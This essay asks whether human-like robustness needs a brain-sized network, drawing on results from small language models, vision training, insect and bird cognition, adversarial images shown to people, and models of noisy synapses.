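Quantisation, which stores each parameter in fewer bits, harms small language models more than large ones. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025), reducing parameters from eight bits to four lowered a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 73.1% to 72.7%. A 0.5-billion-parameter model's score fell from 21.3% to 12.8%, a relative drop of 40%.

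Easy tests can understate how much accuracy a model loses when its numbers are rounded to fewer bits. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that eight-bit models lost almost no accuracy, but that heavier rounding reduced accuracy more on difficult tasks than on easy ones. According to *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), heavily rounded models also write longer chains of reasoning, especially small models on hard problems, and those that lose the most accuracy tend to write the most. The extra tokens use up some of the computation that rounding saves on each token.

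Reasoning before answering may also protect a small model from the effects of quantisation. *Small Reasoning Models are Instruction Followers in Function Calling* (2026) tested whether models could choose the right software tool and fill in its settings. Quantisation cut the score from 62.3% to 16.8% for a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that answered directly, but only from 94.1% to 93.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that reasoned first. The paper suggests that the written reasoning corrects errors caused by quantisation, but the second model was also nearly seven times larger.

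Pruning harms robustness more than quantisation does. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) tested models on altered versions of GSM8K problems and found that quantised models did about as well as the uncompressed ones, while the accuracy of pruned models fell drastically. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, reports the same contrast from other studies. As with vision networks, a model that was small from the start might not have this weakness.

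### Seven million parameters

In 2025, a small network that was not a language model beat several large language models of the time on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles intended to test generalisation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. *Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks*, a 2025 paper by Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, describes the network, which has only 7 million parameters and repeatedly revises its own draft answer. The network solved 45% of the puzzles in the test's first version and 8% in the harder second version. One of the models it beat, DeepSeek-R1, has almost 100,000 times as many parameters.

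However, the network had to train on a puzzle's example pairs before it could attempt that puzzle, whereas a language model can attempt one it has never seen without further training. The network trained on many rotated and recoloured copies of the pairs and learned a separate code for each puzzle, but it never saw the test answers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined a similar network with 27 million parameters and found that most of its score came from training on the test puzzles' own examples. Large language models have since scored far higher on the test's second version.

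Still, the result is evidence against a general rule that small networks can't generalise. On Sudoku, where the network learned from only 1,000 puzzles, a version with more layers did worse because it fitted the training puzzles too closely. For a narrow task with little data, a small network that reuses its parameters many times can work better than a larger one.

### What else changes with size?

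Models in the same family often learn from nearly the same text, which makes comparisons within a family fairer. But if models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters train on the same amount of text, the larger one takes about nine times as much computation to train. Its robustness could come from the extra parameters or the extra computation, and none of the comparisons within families separate these two explanations. The vision experiments suggest that longer training can partly make up for a smaller network.

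Reasoning time is easier to separate from size, because developers can change it while keeping the model about the same size. DeepSeek's reasoning model has the same number of parameters as the ordinary model it came from, so the fall from 41% to 31% in failed two-step questions must come from how it was trained and how long it reasons. In tests by Wang and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters, solved 45% of the problems without help in at least one of eight attempts. Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters but no reasoning training, solved 15%.

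A small model that reasons for longer may not use less computation than a large one. At two FLOP per parameter for each token, a model with 8 billion parameters that writes 10,000 tokens uses 1.6 × 10^14 FLOP, the same as a model with 80 billion parameters that writes 1,000. If the two are equally robust, the smaller model achieves that robustness with less memory but the same amount of computation.

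## Does human-like robustness need a network the size of the brain?

Small language models can match larger ones on a standard test and still do worse when the problems change. Combined with the brain estimates, results like this suggest an argument that human-level AI can't run on much less computation than a brain:

1. Small networks that match people on tests are less robust than people.
2. The gap closes mainly when networks get larger.
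3. Closing it completely takes a network about the size of the brain.
4. Human-level AI therefore needs about as much computation as a brain.

Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) makes the fullest case for the first three steps, though it rates the proposal "unlikely". GPT-3 had about 1/600 as many parameters as the brain has synapses, yet it stored far more facts than any person does and made mistakes that no person would. Gwern suggests that people know fewer facts but avoid such mistakes because the brain has many more connections than it needs to fit its experience. The spare capacity would help it find simple, general rules instead of memorising examples. If so, a language model with human-like robustness might need more than ten trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion, about as many as the brain has synapses.

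The first step fits much of the evidence on small language models. But even if the second and third steps are also right, the conclusion depends on how often a network uses its parameters. A model with 100 trillion parameters that processed 100 tokens per second would perform 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s if it used every parameter for each token, 20 times Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. If it used under 4% of them for each token, as Kimi K3 does, it would perform about 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, slightly less than his estimate.

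### Better training without a larger network

More varied training images made CLIP more robust, and reasoning training reduced a DeepSeek model's failures on two-step questions without adding parameters. Longer reasoning takes more computation per answer, so using it instead of a larger network may not reduce the total computation. A better training method need not increase the computation needed to run the finished network.

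One such method imitates how children's eyesight develops. Infants' vision is blurred, with low contrast and weak colours, and takes years to mature. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) trained networks on pictures that gradually became clearer. Each pass through the data represented about two months of life, up to the age of 25. After training, they showed the networks pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. Adults identify the object by its shape about 96% of the time, while most networks do so 20 to 40% of the time.

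After ordinary training, a ResNet-50 classified pictures by shape 34% of the time. The gradual training raised this to 70%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 63% to 65%. More extreme settings raised the shape figure to 83%, with a loss of about four points of accuracy, and then to 90%, which is within the human range. Showing the same mixture of clear and degraded pictures in random order worked less well.

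Lu and colleagues also tested whether networks could spot simple shapes hidden in scenes. ResNet-50 found 9% of them after ordinary training and 36% after gradual training, compared with 15% for the far larger GPT-4o. Gradual training also made networks more resistant to distortions and attacks. People find the hidden shapes easily, so the method doesn't close the whole gap. But the improvement required no extra parameters, which counts against the second step.

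Gwern's own example of grokking also counts against it. A small network learning a kind of arithmetic first memorises its training examples and fails on all others. If training continues long enough, the network sometimes finds a general method and begins to get the others right, without any added parameters. Penalties that discourage memorising make this change more likely. Gwern thinks training a full-sized language model long enough to produce the same effect would be impossibly expensive, so it isn't clear how much grokking would help outside small problems.

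### Is the required size near the brain's?

Gwern bases the figure of 100 trillion parameters on Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness. Bubeck and Sellke guessed that image networks were about 100 times too small to be robust. A network 100 times larger than GPT-3 would have 17.5 trillion parameters, but reaching 100 trillion would require one almost 600 times larger. The guess was also speculative, and the law may not apply to language models. The match with the brain's synapse count is therefore very weak evidence.

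The vision experiments offer somewhat better support for the third step. The formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted to their results implies that matching people on tiny pictures under attack would take several trillion parameters, about 20,000 times as many as their best network had. If the visual cortex has 1 to 10% of the brain's synapses, it has between 10^12 and 10^14, a range that includes the formula's estimate. However, this is a very long extrapolation, and it concerns deliberate attacks rather than ordinary changes to the pictures.

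### Bees that recognise "the same"

Animals test the third step more directly, because some very small brains can apply what they learn to unfamiliar things. A honeybee has fewer than a million neurons, compared with a person's 86 billion. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews experiments in which bees passed a sample at the entrance to a Y-shaped maze, then chose between two stimuli at the fork. They found sugar water if they chose the one that matched the sample.

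After 60 trials with blue and yellow discs, bees also chose the match when the experimenters switched to black-and-white stripes, which they hadn't seen in the maze before. Bees trained on stripes could do the same with colours, and the rule also transferred between smells and colours. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* notes that nobody had shown such transfer between senses even in non-human primates. In *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, bees matched patterns by the number of items in them, for example three blue dots with three yellow lemons.

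Skeptics have suggested that the bees were only following their habit of staying with one kind of flower. Giurfa replies that this habit depends on finding food at the flower, and the sample in the maze had none. Other bees learned to choose the stimulus that differed from the sample, which the habit can't explain.

A more serious objection is that bees may use a simple trick that works on the new stimuli. *High-Speed Videography Reveals How Honeybees Can Turn a Spatial Concept Learning Task Into a Simple Discrimination Task* describes bees that solved a test of spatial relations by flying in a fixed way and inspecting the parts of each pattern in turn. They may not have needed an abstract idea of how the parts were arranged. Robustness concerns how well an animal performs on new inputs, so such a trick still counts, but only for the inputs it works on.

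The bees' abilities have narrow limits. They began to fail at matching numbers when the sample had four items. In *Conceptualization of relative size by honeybees*, they applied a rule about larger and smaller shapes to new ones only if the shapes contrasted strongly enough for one type of receptor in their eyes. The bees in such experiments are experienced foragers, and evolution has shaped their brains, so 60 trials are only a small part of what prepared them for the task. This preparation affects how hard it would be to train a similar network, but not how large the finished network has to be. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* presents a network, modelled on part of the insect brain, that can learn sameness and difference.

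### Crows, ravens and monkeys

Birds of the crow family can do harder tasks. In *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022) trained two crows to peck brackets on a screen in nested order, such as { } and { [ ] }. They then showed the crows round and square brackets together for the first time and rewarded any order. The crows produced a nested order, such as ( [ ] ), in 38% of these trials, compared with the 8% expected from random pecking. The crows did about as well as children and better than monkeys, although the monkeys caught up after more training.

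Ravens match chimpanzees on a test of self-control, in which the animal must reach food through the open end of a transparent tube instead of pecking or grabbing at the wall. The chimpanzee's brain is more than 25 times larger, according to *Bird brains* (Chappell, 2016). The difference in neurons is smaller, because songbirds have about twice as many as primates with brains of similar mass, but the raven would still have only roughly a twelfth as many as the chimpanzee. However, this was a single test, and experience with transparent objects may affect the results.

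Training also changes how well a brain of fixed size generalises. *Corvids Outperform Pigeons and Primates in Learning a Basic Concept* (2017) describes magpies that learned to judge whether two pictures were the same. After training on only eight pictures, they partly applied the rule to new ones and did better than monkeys. After training on 128, both magpies and monkeys did as well on new pictures as on familiar ones. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) covers another bird of the crow family, trained on 8 to 1,024 pictures. Each doubling of the training set improved performance on new pictures by about the same amount.

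None of these animals can do everything that people do, and *Crows Rival Monkeys in Cognitive Capacity* acknowledges that many of the birds' reported abilities could be adaptations to particular problems. People may therefore need large brains to generalise across so many subjects. But the animal experiments are good evidence that generalising well on any one task doesn't take a brain the size of ours. A machine that only wrote software might therefore need far fewer parameters than one that did everything a person does.

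Levels of intelligence may also differ in how the brain is organised, rather than in its size. Wack (2026) proposes that rodents, primates, humans and cetaceans have differently organised brains, and that enlarging one kind would not produce the next. The proposal is theoretical, but if it is right, comparing total numbers of synapses could miss the most important difference.

### Do adversarial images mislead people?

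The third step takes human robustness as the target, but people are not completely immune to adversarial images. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) briefly showed people altered pictures and asked them to choose between two categories. People made more mistakes when the pictures had an alteration designed to fool networks than when they had the same alteration turned upside down.

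Those changes were fairly large, so further experiments used smaller ones and gave people unlimited time. In one, participants saw two nearly identical versions of a picture, each altered to make networks classify it as a different object. They were asked, for example, which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. With changes of at most 2 on the 255-point colour scale, 52% of people's choices matched the networks', when guessing would give 50%. The effect was reliable across hundreds of participants, and it grew with larger changes.

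A network that the experimenters hadn't used to design the changes made the predicted choice 85.3% of the time. Using a separate network makes the comparison fairer, but it probably resembled the design networks more than a brain does. The human figure measures only how well attacks on networks carry over to people, not how well an attack designed for people would work.

People are also far less affected than one might conclude from the 52%, because the question forced them to pick up on a faint signal. When they only had to name what was in a picture, they made few mistakes even with changes of up to 16. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people resist the attacks because they learn from richer experience, use vision for many purposes, represent objects in three dimensions and have brains with many feedback connections. They don't list a larger brain as a reason, although some of these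 four might require more neurons.

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports that people can often work out what a network will mistake an image for. Other researchers have replied that the agreement between people and networks is weak and depends on which images people see. The people in the study were also guessing the network's mistake, which is different from making it themselves.

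### Spare parts for a noisy brain

The brain may be large partly because its neurons are unreliable, a problem computers don't have. If 100 neurons carry the same signal and their errors are independent, averaging their signals reduces the error to a tenth of a single neuron's. If brains did this everywhere, a digital network with a hundredth as many units might do the same work, but nobody knows how common such duplication is.

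Extra connections can also help a brain learn. Raman and O'Leary (2018), in *Fundamental bounds on learning performance in neural circuits*, trained simulated networks of different sizes on tasks that even the smallest could learn perfectly. The feedback was imperfect, as it would be in a brain. Larger networks learned faster and ended up more accurate when the synapses were reliable. When each synapse had a little noise of its own, performance improved with size up to a point and then got worse.

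Their analysis divides the changes in a network's synapses into three parts:

(rate of change)² = a² + b² + c² × N/T

Here a is the useful part of the change, b is the error from imperfect feedback, c is the noise in each synapse, N is the number of synapses, and T is the time between rounds of feedback. Adding synapses spreads the error b over more of them, so it does less harm. But each new synapse adds its own noise, so the last term grows with N.

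Noisy synapses therefore limit how large a brain can usefully be, even though averaging over noisy neurons is a reason to have more of them. Digital networks don't have this limit, and larger ones may also learn better from imperfect feedback. *Maximization of Learning Speed in the Motor Cortex Due to Neuronal Redundancy* likewise presents a model in which spare neurons speed up learning. So a machine might benefit from spare parameters during training for the same reason as a brain, but its best size could be much larger or smaller than the brain's. Once trained, the machine might not need all its parameters, although pruning them can make it less robust.

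Gwern points out that people can recover remarkably well from losing a large part of the brain early in life, even an entire hemisphere. This suggests that the brain has spare capacity, but a factor of two is small compared with the differences between current models and the brain.

### Learning from little data

The best argument that size matters may be that people learn language from hundreds of times less text than current language models do. Larger networks learn more from each example, so the brain's huge number of connections could explain the difference.

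The difference is less clear for vision. At ten images per second for 16 hours a day, a ten-year-old has seen about two billion images, more than a hundred times as many as ImageNet contains. But most are nearly the same as the one before, so they hold far less information than two billion separate photographs. Gwern also argues that blind or deaf people often have normal reasoning ability, which would be surprising if people needed all that sensory data to become intelligent.

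In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) tested how much a language model can learn from a fixed amount of text if computation is unlimited. Making the model larger and repeating the text helped at first, but eventually the model overfitted. They got much better results by combining larger models with weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero during training. The best weight decay was 30 times stronger than usual. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models improved the results further.

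They project that with 200 million tokens, the full combination could match their starting method trained on about five times as much text. In a separate test on mathematical text, their methods matched ordinary further training on 17.5 times as much data. Size therefore helped, but only when the training method prevented overfitting. These gains are much smaller than the gap between people and language models, so people probably have some other advantage, such as a better learning rule or what evolution built into the brain.

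### Telling the explanations apart

Gwern proposes training models with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, repeatedly raising and lowering the size of the adjustments, and then testing them on adversarial images and hard arithmetic. Success would not show whether size or the training method was responsible. To find out, researchers would also have to train small models by the new method and large ones by the ordinary method, using the same data. If the small models improved as much as the large ones, the second step of the argument would be wrong. If only the large ones improved, researchers could measure how quickly the benefit shrinks as models grow, and whether it disappears well before 100 trillion parameters.

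Researchers could test whether the brain's size helps it compensate for noisy neurons by adding random errors to each unit of an artificial network. If noisy networks had to be much larger to reach the same robustness, some of the brain's size would probably be there to compensate for noise. Compressing a large, robust network would show whether it still needs its size after training. Researchers would have to test the compressed network on new kinds of input as well as on the usual test.

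Animal experiments could also help. Researchers have mostly tested whether bees and crows can apply a rule to new objects, not how well they recognize familiar objects that are blurred, partly covered or deliberately altered. If bees coped with such changes as well as people do, on tasks that both can perform, that would be strong evidence that this kind of robustness doesn't require 10^14 synapses.
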